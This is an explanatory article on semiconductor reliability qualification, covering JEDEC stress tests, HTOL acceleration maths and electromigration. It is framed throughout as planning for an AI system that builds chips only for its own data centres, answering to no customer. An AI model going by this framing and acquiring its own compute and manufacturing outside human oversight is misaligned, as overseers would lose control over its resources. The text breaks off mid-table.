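# Which chip reliability tests could an AI actor shorten or skip if it made chips only for itself?

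## What reliability qualification is and who sets its targets

Reliability qualification is the set of stress tests that a new chip or manufacturing process must pass before its maker accepts it for volume use. Engineers run samples hot, at raised voltage, in damp air or through repeated heating and cooling, then count how many fail. Buyers want to know whether a chip will still work in five or ten years but can't wait that long to find out, so the tests use harsh conditions to estimate this in weeks or months.

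The best-known standard for these tests is JESD47, published by JEDEC, the industry body that writes common specifications for semiconductors. JEDEC wrote it for chips that one party sells to another. An AI system that made chips only for its own data centres would be both maker and customer, and it might accept more failures and shorter lives to get the chips sooner. How much testing it could cut depends on which kinds of chip failure each test is meant to catch.

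### How chips fail over time

Kioxia's *Reliability Handbook* (2025) defines reliability as the ability of an item to function as required, without failure, for a given period under given conditions. The Japanese memory-chip maker takes this definition from a national standard. The definition doesn't set the period, the conditions or what counts as failure, and someone has to set all three before a test can have a pass mark.

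The failure rate of a large batch of chips, plotted against time, usually has the shape of a bathtub. It starts high and falls during the first weeks or months, as chips with hidden manufacturing defects fail. Shauly (2025), in course slides from the chip manufacturer Tower Semiconductor, gives a stray conducting particle as a typical cause of these early-life failures. The rate then stays low for a long time, with a few chips failing at scattered times. Finally, it rises because of wear-out, the gradual physical damage that eventually affects every chip.

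Engineers often describe all three stretches with one formula, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate is proportional to *t*^(*m* − 1), where *t* is time and *m* is a number they fit to the data. The rate falls when *m* is below 1, stays constant when *m* is 1, and rises when *m* is above 1. Early-life defects are rare, so testing for them takes a lot of chips but not much time. Wear-out affects every specimen, so a few dozen are enough, but the test has to cover the whole intended life.

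Kioxia says that the failure rate of semiconductors tends to keep falling through the middle of the textbook curve, rather than staying flat, because the failures there come from milder defects that got through the maker's screening. It also says that owners retire most chips before they wear out. A user who wants only a few years from a chip may therefore not need all of its potential life, though Kioxia makes memory, and a processor that runs hot around the clock could have much less margin.

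The usual unit for failure rate is the FIT, one failure per billion device-hours (a thousand chips running for an hour make a thousand device-hours). AMD's *Reliability Monitor Program* uses a threshold of 26 FIT for its FPGAs, which are chips that customers can rewire by software. Below that rate, AMD tests a process more than four years old twice a year instead of four times. A year has 8,760 hours, so 26 FIT is 26 × 8,760 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or about 0.023% of chips per year. In a fleet of 100,000, that is about 23 failures a year. A user willing to lose 1% of its chips every year could tolerate about 1,140 FIT. A FIT figure covers only the low middle of the bathtub curve and doesn't show when wear-out begins. A chip type could run at 26 FIT for six years, and then almost all of its chips could fail in the seventh.

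Engineers speed up the damage to learn in a few months how a chip will hold up in its seventh year. Heat and extra voltage accelerate most of the relevant physical processes. If one hour under stress does as much harm as 50 hours of normal use, the acceleration factor is 50, and ten weeks in the oven simulate nearly ten years in service. This works only if the stress causes the same failure that normal use would. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2009), an earlier edition of JESD47, warns that storing chips at too high a temperature can create failures that would never occur in service, and that storage above 180 °C can also suppress a real one, the slow movement of metal under mechanical stress.

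### Function, yield and reliability

A new design also needs functional validation, which establishes that it computes the right answers, and sufficient yield, which is the share of chips that work when made. Reliability concerns what happens to the working chips afterwards. Chipmakers treat these separately in practice. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, listed process yield and product reliability as distinct commitments to its customers in its 2022 annual report. JEDEC's 2009 edition allows a maker to follow a minor change to a chip's logic with functional verification alone, without new stress tests.

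Yield loss and early-life failure share a cause. A particle that bridges two wires kills the chip at the factory and lowers yield, while one that almost bridges them may kill the chip months later. But a maker sees bad logic or poor yield within days of getting finished wafers back. Reliability problems take longer to appear, so reliability tests are the ones that could delay a factory that is otherwise ready to run.

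### What goes into the oven

Qualification divides according to what the engineers are stressing.

In process qualification, chipmakers stress the manufacturing process itself. The samples are mostly special test structures, such as long thin wires, single transistors and small patches of insulator, made to break in a measurable way. The tests focus on wear-out, for which JEDEC's 2009 edition names five mechanisms to consider: electromigration (movement of metal atoms in a wire under current), time-dependent dielectric breakdown (gradual damage to a thin insulator under voltage until it conducts), two kinds of transistor ageing, and stress-driven movement of metal. A maker needs these results when it introduces a new process or a relevant new material, but JEDEC does not require it to repeat the tests for every new chip.

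JEDEC has a separate set of guidelines, with two levels, for foundries, the factories that build chips to other firms' designs. Level 1 uses test structures to find weaknesses. Level 2 stresses a functioning circuit to show that the process meets the demands of projected or known applications. Shauly says this circuit is typically a block of memory or a pilot product, and that the foundry, the customer or an outside laboratory may run the tests.

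Product qualification tests finished, packaged chips of one design. The main test is the high-temperature operating life test (HTOL), in which samples run hot and at raised voltage, usually for 1,000 hours. The maker must also run some quick checks on each design, such as tests of resistance to static electricity and to latch-up, a self-sustaining short circuit that a voltage spike can trigger. JEDEC normally asks for samples from three manufacturing lots, but it accepts samples from one if the design belongs to a family that has already qualified.

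Package tests expose the same kind of finished part to humidity, hot storage and temperature swings, mainly to find weak joints, cracks and corrosion. JEDEC points out that they also test the silicon, because the package strains it. That interaction matters more as makers put several chips in one package. Traditionally, the silicon accounted for most of a product's FIT rate. Engineers from Marvell and AMD led a workshop at IRPS, a reliability physics symposium, on how to draw the bathtub curve at all for multi-chip products.

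The rules on what counts as new are strict. Under the 2009 edition, shrinking the feature size by more than 20% makes a new process, and changing the wiring metal, the lithography wavelength or the gate material calls for requalification. So does using a manufacturing line that has not yet qualified for the process. TSMC put even N3P, a faster version of its existing 3-nanometre process, through its own reliability certification, according to the company's annual report for 2024. An AI project that built its own factory would meet most of these conditions from the start, and it would have no older family of chips whose results it could reuse.

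### Where the targets come from

JEDEC's level 1 and 2 guidelines describe how to run the tests but give no pass or fail values, which have to come from the chip's expected use. The 2009 edition of JESD47 lists a few assumed uses, with a lifetime and a number of temperature swings for each.

| Use | Lifetime | Temperature swings over that life |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 4 years | 1,500 of 15 °C |
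| Desktop | 5 years | 2,000 of 40 °C |
| Networking | 10 years | 3,000 of 30 °C |
| Server | 11 years | 44 of 40 °C |
| Telecom, controlled climate | 15 years | 5,500 of 6 °C |
| Telecom, uncontrolled climate | 15 years | 5,500 of 25 °C |

These figures are in an informative annex, where JEDEC uses them only as a sanity check on the temperature-cycling test. Passing JESD47 does not show that a chip will last 11 years in a server. JEDEC likewise says that the standard duration of its operating life test does not necessarily demonstrate the lifetime that a particular use requires.

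The server row shows how far a default test can exceed a known use. It assumes 44 large temperature swings in 11 years, or four shutdowns a year. By JEDEC's conversion, the standard cycling test is equivalent to more than 14,000 swings of that size, over 300 times as many. An AI data centre may not resemble JEDEC's server, because the row leaves out the many smaller swings a processor goes through as its power draw rises and falls with its workload, but an owner could measure those and set the test accordingly.

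JEDEC used to recommend that sort of tailoring. In 2009 it called tests tailored to established use conditions "the preferred approach" and pointed to a companion document, JESD94. That phrase was gone by the 2018 edition, which describes the set as a generic qualification for a range of use conditions and says only that makers can develop additional tailored tests with JESD94. The 2022 edition keeps that wording. The current edition, from August 2025, still presents the tests as a baseline set for accepting new devices. The shift suits a supplier who sells one part to thousands of buyers. It matters less to a maker with one known use, because JESD94 remains current.

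JEDEC's *Application Specific Qualification Using Knowledge Based Test Methodology* (JESD94, 2015) gives a method for deriving a test's conditions and duration from how the device will be used. It leaves out tests that are essentially pass/fail, such as static discharge and latch-up, which have no lifetime to adjust. It also assumes that the maker already knows which failure mechanisms are relevant and how to model them. A maker with a mature process can meet that condition fairly easily, but one with a new factory and new materials may not know what will fail, even if it knows the exact temperature of every rack.

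The tolerable share of failures is also a choice. IEEE (2020) slides on packaging set "high" expectations at 100 defective parts per million and 0.1%, which costs more, and give 500 per million and 1% as a balance of cost and quality. TSMC's *Automotive Service Package* has its own reliability specifications, strict enough for products to last the application's lifetime. IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2021), the international counterpart to JESD47, lets manufacturers vary sample sizes to reduce cost.

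JEDEC's 2018 edition shows how a looser target reduces the number of chips tested. If 231 sampled chips come through a stress test without a failure, the maker can be 90% confident that no more than 1% of the population is defective, because a population with 1% defects would produce 231 good samples only about one time in ten (0.99 to the power 231 is 0.098). If 75 samples pass without a failure, the maker can be 90% confident only that no more than 3.1% are defective. So tripling the tolerable share of bad chips cuts the sample by two thirds, but the remaining samples stay in the oven just as long. In this scheme, tolerating more failures saves chips and test equipment, while shortening the test requires a shorter intended life or a harsher stress.

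### The self-supplying actor

A self-supplying actor is an organisation or AI system that makes chips only for its own use and answers to no outside customer. A cloud company that designs its own processors and has a foundry build them does not meet this definition, because the foundry qualifies its process with all its customers in mind. The company could relax the tests on its own product, but would have much less say over the tests on the process.

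Much of the reason for reliability testing disappears when a chipmaker is its own customer. JEDEC says its standards are meant to remove misunderstandings between manufacturers and purchasers, and both its 2018 suggestions for departing from the default, on sample plans and on unusual applications, involve agreement between supplier and customer. An actor making chips only for itself would have no contract specifying a failure rate, no warranty obligations and no risk of a recall. It could also avoid some waiting. When the chipmaker onsemi added a plant in China to assemble one type of package, its *Final Product/Process Change Notification* (2024) gave customers six months' notice, from 30 April to a first shipping date of 30 October, "or earlier if approved by customer". An actor supplying itself would not have to give that notice.

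An AI actor that makes chips only for itself also knows where they will run. A seller has to allow for varied conditions, such as a desktop that is switched off every night or a telecom cabinet in the sun. The self-supplying actor chooses the coolant temperature, voltage and workload, and if tests reveal a weakness, it can run the chips below their rated limits, which engineers call derating. It can also change what counts as a failure. JEDEC counts a chip as failed if it no longer meets its specification after stress, so an owner willing to run a slowed chip at a lower clock speed can write a specification that allows it.

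An AI actor that makes chips only for itself still needs chips that work. A seller whose chip fails in the field owes the buyer at most a replacement and some goodwill, while the self-supplying actor also loses the computing and has no one to compensate it. Having no customers also doesn't help the actor understand its own manufacturing process, so a test that might reveal an unsuspected flaw in a new factory is worth as much to it as to any seller, possibly more.

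Whether a test can be shortened or skipped therefore depends on whether its length or severity follows from the intended lifetime, and on whether it delays production. A test that must cover ten years of wear can be shortened if the owner wants only two, whereas a latch-up check takes the same short time whatever the intended lifetime. Makers can start volume manufacturing before qualification has finished, which is called at-risk production. A 1,000-hour test that runs during this production may not delay it, but a bad result would mean losing chips already made.

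## The thousand-hour operating life test

The high-temperature operating life test (HTOL) runs for 1,000 hours, or just under six weeks. Because the whole circuit is working throughout, HTOL can catch any weakness that heat, voltage and switching make worse, including ones the engineers didn't think to look for. The maker can calculate how much service the test represents. A self-supplying actor that needed its chips for less time and tolerated more failures would need a much shorter test if they ran cool, but could need a longer one than the standard if they ran hot.

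### How the test runs

JEDEC asks for 77 chips from each of three production lots, 231 in all. A lot is a batch of wafers that goes through the factory together, and the three lots must not be consecutive, so that the sample reflects how the process varies over time. The chips must go through every step of normal production, including burn-in (a short hot run that weeds out weak chips) if the maker uses it. For a single unique and expensive component, JEDEC accepts a third as many chips.

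Engineers first measure every chip. Analog Devices' *How Do We Ensure Zero Failures During Qualification of Highly Complex Integrated* (2024), which describes the testing of a 37-watt chip for radar and space equipment, recommends giving each unit a serial number so that engineers can compare its readings before and after the test. Analog Devices passes a unit if its readings have drifted by less than 10%.

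The engineers then plug the chips into boards in a heated chamber and run signals that exercise as much of the circuit as possible. JEDEC's *Temperature, Bias, and Operating Life* (2017) requires a junction temperature, meaning the temperature of the transistors, of at least 125 °C. A powerful chip heats itself, so the chamber may be much cooler than that. The supply voltage is normally the datasheet maximum, usually 5% to 10% above nominal, but the maker may raise it up to the rated limit beyond which the voltage could damage the chip. JEDEC revised the method in 2022, and IEC adopted that edition as an international standard in December 2025.

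The engineers stop at intervals to test the chips. Efinix, which makes programmable chips, gives results at 168, 500 and 1,000 hours in its *Titanium Quarterly Ongoing Reliability Report* (2025). Before each readout, the chips normally have to cool to 55 °C or below with the voltage still on, because some kinds of damage partly heal in a hot chip once the voltage is off. The engineers then have 168 hours to finish measuring. If they run late, they must put the chips back under stress for a day or more before testing them. Heating, cooling and measuring don't count towards the 1,000 hours, so the whole test takes more than six weeks.

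The product passes if none of the 231 chips fails. Qualcomm's *Part reliability* lists this result for one Qualcomm product, and Efinix reports the same for one of its 16-nanometre chips. JEDEC lets the maker discount a failure that the stress did not cause. Analog Devices attributes a significant portion of qualification failures to outside factors such as power glitches, and it had to solder small adaptor boards onto its own HTOL boards to correct their clock circuit.

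### Where the 1,000 hours come from

To estimate how far a higher temperature speeds up the damage, chip engineers use the Arrhenius equation:

AF = exp[ (*E*ₐ / *k*) × (1/*T*use − 1/*T*stress) ]

AF is the acceleration factor. *T*use and *T*stress are the junction temperatures in service and in the test, in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. *E*ₐ is the activation energy in eV, the energy barrier that atoms or electrons must overcome for the damage to proceed. The higher the barrier, the more sensitive the damage is to temperature.

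JEDEC's example assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a test at 125 °C and a chip that runs at 55 °C. With the temperatures in kelvin, the difference between 1/328.15 and 1/398.15 is 0.000536. Multiplying that by 0.7 ÷ 0.00008617, which is about 8,123, gives 4.35, and *e* to the power 4.35 is about 78. JEDEC gives 78.6 because of rounding. At that rate, 1,000 hours of stress correspond to about 78,000 hours of service, or nine years.

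But 55 °C is mild for a processor that computes around the clock. If the chip runs at 85 °C, the factor falls to 9.8, and the same test represents only 13 months of use. Microchip's *SAMA7G5/D6 Series Product Lifetime Estimation* (2025) lists such factors for a family of small processors in steps of five degrees, and they match an activation energy of 0.7 eV. The table shows how long a test would have to run, given these factors, to cover two years of continuous service (17,520 hours).

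| Running temperature | Acceleration factor | What 1,000 stress hours stand for | Stress hours needed for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 77.7 | 8.9 years | 225 |
| 70 °C | 26.3 | 3.0 years | 670 |
| 85 °C | 9.8 | 1.1 years | 1,800 |
| 105 °C | 2.9 | 4 months | 6,000 |

An actor that wanted two years from chips running at 55 °C could stop the test after nine or ten days. At 85 °C it would need 1,800 hours, longer than the standard 1,000, so settling for a shorter life saves time only if the chips run cool enough. A self-supplying actor would control the cooling, and running its chips at 70 °C instead of 85 °C would cut the test to 670 hours.

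The maker can also test at a higher temperature. *MIL-STD-883G* (1993), a US military test standard, allows an accelerated life test if it is equivalent to 1,000 hours at 125 °C. Damage with an activation energy of 0.7 eV proceeds 3.3 times as fast at 150 °C as at 125 °C, which would cut 1,800 hours to about 540. But the chips may fail in ways they never would in service, or they may overheat. A hotter chip leaks more current, which heats it further, and JEDEC warns makers to design the test circuit so that it doesn't contribute to this thermal runaway.

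These results are very sensitive to the activation energy. Analog Devices calculates that 1,000 hours at 125 °C are equivalent to 13.6 years at 70 °C, a factor of about 118. At 0.7 eV the factor would be 26, or three years, so Analog Devices must be assuming about 1.0 eV. JEDEC warns that some products have lower values, such as 0.4 eV, at which the same test would represent only nine months. Electronics Cooling's *Rethinking Thermal Design Priorities in Electronics Packaging* (2026) says the activation energy varies even among the failure types that obey the equation, and that most of those types also depend on something besides heat.

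An actor with a new process would have to measure that process's activation energy by making specimens fail at several temperatures. If it assumed 0.7 eV and the true figure was 0.4 eV, a test representing two years of use at 85 °C would need about 4,800 hours, more than six months.

### Adding voltage

Raising the voltage shortens the test further, and for chips that run hot it can account for most of the reduction. Microchip finds that each extra 0.1 V makes its processors age 2.72 times as fast. At that rate, a chip that runs at 85 °C in service and gets an extra 0.1 V in the test ages about 27 times as fast as in service, so 660 hours of stress match two years of use. With an extra 0.2 V, about 240 hours are enough.

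Microchip seems to have relied heavily on higher voltage to speed up its own qualification test. It credits its industrial parts with 29,576 hours of life at 125 °C and 1.15 V. If the test ran for the usual 1,000 hours at 125 °C, voltage alone must have sped it up about thirtyfold, which would take roughly 0.34 V above the normal supply.

Microchip's parts run at 1.05 to 1.25 V. Advanced processors run at lower voltages, and each manufacturing process responds differently, so an actor couldn't simply reuse the factor of 2.72. Raising the voltage doesn't speed up all kinds of damage equally. JEDEC says it accelerates the breakdown of thin insulators, but the movement of metal in the wires depends mainly on current and heat. A test that relies on higher voltage may therefore cover two years of one kind of damage and only a few months of another.

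The owner can also run the chip at a lower voltage. Microchip estimates 32,011 hours of life at 105 °C for a processor running at 1 GHz and 1.25 V, and 87,015 hours at 800 MHz and 1.15 V. Running a fifth slower at the lower voltage extends the chip's estimated life from less than four years to almost ten.

Microchip also shows how to convert mixed use into equivalent hours at 125 °C and 1.15 V. In its example, a chip has to last 60,000 hours, split equally among four conditions. The quarter at 125 °C and 1.25 V accounts for 95% of the ageing and brings the total to 42,799 equivalent hours, but the test covered only 29,576. If the owner held the voltage to 1.15 V during that quarter, the total would fall to about 17,000 hours, which the existing test covers. An AI system that schedules its own data centre could enforce this limit on every chip.

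### What a clean result proves

The acceleration factor also affects what the test shows about the failure rate. If chips fail at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failures in *N* device-hours is *e*^(−λ*N*). The upper limit on λ at 90% confidence is the rate at which that chance is one in ten, which gives λ*N* = 2.303. At 60% confidence, λ*N* = 0.916.

In the 55 °C case, 231 chips times 1,000 hours times 77.7 is about 18 million device-hours of service. If no chips fail, the failure rate is at most 51 FIT (0.04% of chips a year) at 60% confidence, or 128 FIT (0.11%) at 90%. In the 85 °C case, the same test represents only 2.25 million device-hours, and the limits rise to about 410 and 1,020 FIT. Even the higher limit is less than 1% of chips a year.

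Chipmakers already use looser limits to start production early. Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips that AMD bought in 2022, ran the standard test on three lots of 77 chips but judged the results by failure rate. According to its *Device Reliability Report* (2022), Xilinx released a first phase of production once the data met 200 FIT and the other tests were satisfactory, and a second phase once the data met 50 FIT. Under the assumptions in JEDEC's example, 231 chips running without a failure would demonstrate a rate of 200 FIT at 60% confidence after about 255 hours, and 50 FIT after about 1,020. If Xilinx calculated it that way, it could have begun production after about a quarter of the test.

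A self-supplying actor could go much further than Xilinx. If it accepted losing 5% of its chips a year, its limit would be about 5,700 FIT. To show with 90% confidence that its chips met that limit, it would need to stress 231 of them without a failure for only 22 hours in the 55 °C case, or 180 hours in the 85 °C case.

A test this short would often reject good chips. If the true rate were 2% a year, well within the actor's limit, the 22-hour test would still have about a 60% chance of at least one failure. Allowing one failure would help a little, but the test would then have to last 38 hours in the cool case and about 300 in the hot one. An actor that wanted both a quick test and few false alarms would need to test more chips. If a chip failed, the actor could also continue the test and find the cause instead of rejecting the product.

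### Why a short pass doesn't cover month twelve

The 22-hour figure is valid only if the failure rate stays constant. At an acceleration factor of 78, 22 hours of testing age the 231 chips by about ten weeks of service, so the test can't show whether the rate stays the same for the other 42 weeks of the year.

That assumption is cautious for early-life failures, which become rarer with time, but it is badly wrong for wear-out, where *m* in the Weibull formula is above 1. At the same 90% confidence, a 22-hour test of 231 chips with no failures is compatible with 22% of the chips failing in their first year if *m* = 2, and 72% if *m* = 3. If a flaw in the wiring or insulation killed nearly every chip at about month twelve, the test would not detect it.

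More samples wouldn't solve this. By the constant-rate formula, testing 2,310 chips for 2.2 hours is as good as testing 231 for 22 hours, but the 2,310 chips would only have reached the equivalent of their first week of use. Reaching the equivalent of month twelve takes 113 hours in the cool case and about 900 in the hot one.

An actor that knew *m* could save some of that time. If *m* were 3, a run of about 65 hours without failures in the cool case, or 520 in the hot one, would be enough to bound first-year losses at 5%. But the actor can only learn *m* by running specimens until they fail, which HTOL normally doesn't do. JEDEC points makers to the wear-out tests of process qualification for that.

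HTOL can give some warning of wear-out if engineers record how far each chip has drifted as well as whether it failed. *Accelerating NPI with Deep Data* (Rajendiran, 2025) reports on a webinar by proteanTecs, which sells small monitoring circuits for this purpose. The circuits can continuously measure how much timing margin the real signal paths have left during the test. If the margin shrinks steadily, engineers can estimate when it will run out. This works for gradual slowing, but an insulator that fails suddenly may show little change beforehand.

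The actor's safest shortcut is therefore to make the test just long enough to cover the full life it wants from its chips, and perhaps to decide at one of the usual readouts. By the 168-hour readout, the test has aged chips meant to run at 55 °C by about 18 months, but chips meant to run at 85 °C by less than ten weeks, so the actor would have learned little about how long the hotter chips last.

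### Chips that draw a kilowatt

All these calculations assume that the maker can hold its chips at 125 °C and raised voltage for as long as it likes. This is becoming difficult with the largest AI processors. *Burn-In at an Inflection Point* (Israni, 2026), the keynote at a chip-testing conference, listed chips tested on a high-power stress system. Most of the older ones drew between 12 and 700 watts, while those still in development included a 1,500-watt AI chip and a 1,700-watt network processor.

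Israni says that it is hard to reproduce the changing loads of real use under traditional HTOL conditions, and that the test may need to run longer to make up for weaker acceleration. SEMICON Taiwan's *Redefining Reliability through Design for Testing*, the programme entry for another industry talk, describes traditional methods as near "their breaking point" with the next generation of AI chips.

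The main difficulty is heat. A full sample of 231 chips at 1,200 watts each draws about 277 kilowatts, and extra voltage increases that. If the cooling can't keep up, the engineers have to lower the voltage or the temperature, or leave part of each chip idle. For a chip that normally runs at 85 °C, testing at only 115 °C instead of 125 °C would lengthen a test simulating two years of use from 1,800 hours to about 3,000, or 18 weeks, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV. For production burn-in, Israni suggests exercising a quarter of a large chip's cores at a time. If a life test did the same, each core would work for only a quarter of the hours, and damage that depends on switching would take four times as long to build up.

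The heat is also uneven. An AI processor's package holds computing chips and stacks of memory side by side, and Israni says their temperatures can differ by more than 50 °C. At an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a region at 75 °C ages about 19 times more slowly than one at 125 °C. That is harmless if the cooler region also runs much cooler in service, but if it doesn't, the engineers have hardly tested it. Israni thinks ordinary chambers are adequate up to about 200 watts, but packages above a kilowatt need separate temperature control for each zone.

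Testing bare chips on the wafer, before packaging, has the same problem. Current equipment can handle about 3,500 watts per wafer, which is enough for 240 small chips at 15 watts each but only ten chips at 350 watts. For packages of 600 to 2,000 watts, Israni rates wafer-level stress as not viable and package-level stress as limited in realism. The best option is to stress the complete system.

The samples are expensive too. Israni values one packaged module at $20,000 to $40,000 or more, so 231 are worth at least $4.6 million to $9.2 million. JEDEC does not list HTOL as non-destructive, so the maker should count them as lost. Using JEDEC's one-third allowance would cut the cost to a third but triple the lowest failure rate that a test with no failures can rule out. The smaller sample would still be more than enough for an actor willing to lose 5% a year, as long as the failure rate is constant.

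A self-supplying actor could test samples in its own racks, running the actual workload, which an outside test laboratory struggles to imitate. It could speed up aging with warmer coolant and slightly raised voltage, though the stress would be milder than in the standard test. Assuming Microchip's voltage factor, chips run at 105 °C instead of their usual 85 °C, with an extra 0.1 V, would age about nine times as fast as in service. Simulating two years of service would then take roughly 1,900 hours, or eleven and a half weeks.

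## Electromigration tests on the wiring

Engineers test how long a chip's wiring will last by stressing samples until most of them fail, whereas the operating life test stops after a set number of hours, ideally with every chip still working. How long the wiring test takes depends on how hard they stress the wires, so needing one year of service instead of ten doesn't shorten it. A shorter required life does let the owner accept a worse process, push more current through the wires or run them hotter.

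### How current moves metal

Electromigration happens when the electrons in a current collide with the metal's atoms and push them along. *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems* (Sapatnekar, 2026) describes how the damage builds up. Atoms drift from the cathode, where electrons enter the wire, towards the anode, where they leave. The crowding at the anode creates a back-pressure that resists further drift. Tension grows at the cathode, and once it passes a critical level, a void opens and eventually breaks the wire. At the anode, surplus metal can bulge out and short-circuit a neighbouring wire.

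Copper resists electromigration better than aluminium, the older wiring metal. Kioxia found that copper wires lasted about ten times as long as aluminium ones under the same design rules. But copper wires need a thin barrier layer that copper atoms cannot cross, so atoms from the wiring layers above or below can't replace those a wire loses at one end.

Electromigration damages power wires most, because their current always flows the same way. In signal wires the current keeps reversing, which undoes part of the damage. Very short wires can avoid the damage altogether, because the back-pressure balances the push of the electrons before a void forms. This happens when the current density (current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area) times the wire's length stays below a threshold that depends on the process.

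### Thinner wires, new metals and power from the back

Shrinking the wires makes electromigration worse. According to *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* (Islam, 2026), copper's resistivity rises steeply near 25 nanometres, its atoms move faster along the boundaries between crystal grains, and the barrier layers take up a growing share of the space. The higher resistance also heats the wire more, which speeds up electromigration.

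Uneven heating can damage copper wires even without a strong current. In *Cu interconnect lifetime estimation in the presence of thermal gradients*, Ding, Varela Pedreira and colleagues (2025) put a small heater under part of a copper wire and passed only a tiny measuring current through the wire. They ran the samples in ovens at 75 to 200 °C, in tests planned to last 1,750 hours, and found voids above the heater. Their model predicts that a wire one micrometre wide would last 38 years at 100 °C with a local hot spot 67 °C warmer. Modern wires are much narrower, and the team cites an earlier estimate that a temperature difference of just over 25 °C could open voids in copper 10 nanometres wide. The standard formula for electromigration lifetime does not include temperature differences along the wire.

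Ruthenium is one possible replacement for copper in the thinnest wires. *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026) explains that its atoms bind together more strongly than copper's and that it can do without a barrier layer. Gupta, Wu and colleagues at the Belgian research centre imec tested ruthenium vias, the vertical connections between wiring layers, that were about 9 nanometres wide. None had failed after 135 hours at 330 °C and about 10 million amperes per square centimetre (*Two-metal-level semi-damascene interconnect with variable width bottom metal*, 2025). The experiments in *Metal reliability mechanisms in Ruthenium interconnects* suggest that heat may become the limit instead of electromigration, because the current heated the wires by more than 100 °C at the highest density that their estimated lifetime allowed.

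Chipmakers are likely to use ruthenium for some layers and copper for others, so they also have to test the joints between the two metals. In *The Intermixing Study of Cu/Ru Interface in Dual-damascene Scheme for Advanced Interconnect* (2025), Noh, Kim and colleagues ran electromigration tests on copper connected to ruthenium and saw no mixing of the metals.

Another change is to deliver power from the back of the wafer, where there is room for wider wires with less resistance, as imec describes. This lowers the current density in the main power lines but adds new parts, including rails buried beside the transistors. Intel's 18A, the first process with backside power to reach mass production, had no failures in a 1,000-hour bake at 165 °C, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025). A bake involves no current, so it can't reveal electromigration.

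The work on buried rails includes a lot of simulation. *Electromigration degradation of buried power rails considering grain evolution in stacked integration* (2026) describes electromigration as a critical concern in these rails because of extreme current densities and heat. But in the model from *Electromigration Reliability of Buried Power Rails in Vertically Stacked Devices*, a copper line only 25 nanometres high doesn't build up very high stress, though smaller grains raise it. A maker adopting buried rails would need its own measurements to know which effect dominates.

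### Running samples to failure

Engineers usually test single straight wires of fixed length. They heat a batch, pass a high current through each wire and record its resistance. A wire rarely stops conducting all at once, because the barrier layers around a small void still carry some current, so engineers typically count it as failed once its resistance has risen by 10%.

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Electromigration Test Chip Experiments From Realistic Power Grid Structures*, show how quick such a test can be. They built copper power grids, each 100 micrometres square, in a 28-nanometre process. They used resistors in place of ordinary transistors, which would not have survived the test. Heaters on the chip held each grid at 350 °C, while most grids carried 100 milliamperes. The team counted a 5% rise in resistance as failure. On average, the baseline grids failed after 4.0 hours,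 and grids with narrower rails and fewer vias between them failed after 1.3 hours.

To convert hours in the test into years in service, engineers use Black's equation:

*t*₅₀ = (*A* / *j*^*n*) × exp(*E*ₐ / *kT*)

Here *t*₅₀ is the time by which half the specimens have failed, *j* is the current density and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. *E*ₐ is the activation energy and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, as in the Arrhenius equation. *A* depends on the metal and on the wire's structure and size. *EDR-4704A*, a guide from the Japanese electronics industry association JEITA, gives an activation energy of 0.8 to 1.0 eV and an *n* of 1 to 2 for copper. A maker measures its own values by testing at several temperatures and currents.

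The length of the test depends largely on the temperature, and the chip's intended life doesn't affect it. If Yi's baseline grids have an activation energy of 0.9 eV, half of them would fail within 4 hours at 350 °C, 17 hours at 300 °C, four days at 250 °C and five weeks at 200 °C. A maker running the three hottest batches at the same time would have most of its data within about a week.

A hotter test is faster but requires extrapolating further to the chip's operating temperature. *Solute-Aware Stochastic Korhonen Model of Electromigration in Wide vs Near-Bamboo Al-Cu Lines* (2026) simulated aluminium wires containing 2% copper. Black's equation, fitted to hot tests, overestimated the wires' life at 150 °C by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3. The activation energy was higher at the test temperatures than at 150 °C. Pure copper wires aren't made of that alloy, but a maker can't rule out a similar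 change in activation energy in a new metal without some slower, cooler tests.

### From a few grids to a whole chip

Suppose an AI processor of 800 square millimetres consisted of patches of wiring like Yi's baseline grid. It would have 80,000 of them. Suppose also that the wiring runs at 105 °C and each patch carries 25 milliamperes, a quarter of the test current. The chip would then draw 2,000 amperes, or 1,500 watts at 0.75 volts.

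With an activation energy of 0.9 eV, lowering the temperature from 350 °C to 105 °C multiplies the wire's life by about 52,000. With *n* = 1, cutting the current to a quarter multiplies it by another four. The 4-hour life in the test becomes about 830,000 hours, or 95 years.

But 95 years is when half the patches would have failed, and a chip might stop working after the first. If the owner will accept 1% of chips failing, each patch can have only about a one in 8 million chance of failure. Engineers usually assume that the failure times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve with a spread σ. One in 8 million is 5.16 standard deviations below the middle of that curve, so the time to reach it is

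*t* = *t*₅₀ × exp(−5.16 σ)

If σ is 0.3 (an assumed value), 1% of the chips will have failed after 20 years. If σ is 0.5, 1% will have failed after seven years. The spread therefore matters as much as the typical life, and JEITA's *Failure mechanism driven reliability test methods for LSIs* (2001) says that electromigration tests need enough samples to measure both.

The assumed curve matters even more. JEITA notes that the lognormal and Weibull distributions hardly differ near the typical life but differ more where few samples have failed, and that nobody is certain which is correct. A Weibull curve with the same middle and spread as the σ = 0.3 case would put the 1% point at 2.5 years instead of 20. A seller promising ten years would have to find out which curve is right, perhaps by testing far more wires, while an owner who needed the chips to last only one year could accept the process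 under either curve.

Accepting more failures helps much less. In the lognormal case with σ = 0.3, letting 10% of chips fail instead of 1% extends the usable life by only about 15%. At 1.5 times the age when 1% of chips have failed, nearly all of them would have a failed patch.

The example's assumption that one failed patch kills the chip is harsh. Yi's 5% rise in resistance is far from enough to kill a circuit, and Sapatnekar points out that power grids have spare paths and can survive individual failures, although each failure sends more current through the remaining wires.

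### What a shorter life buys

The table shows the higher temperature or current the owner could allow if it accepted a shorter lifetime. It assumes a process that just meets a ten-year target at 105 °C, with an activation energy of 0.9 eV. Each column changes only the temperature or only the current.

| Life wanted | Highest temperature | Highest current if *n* = 1 | Highest current if *n* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
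| 10 years | 105 °C | 1× | 1× |
| 5 years | 115 °C | 2× | 1.4× |
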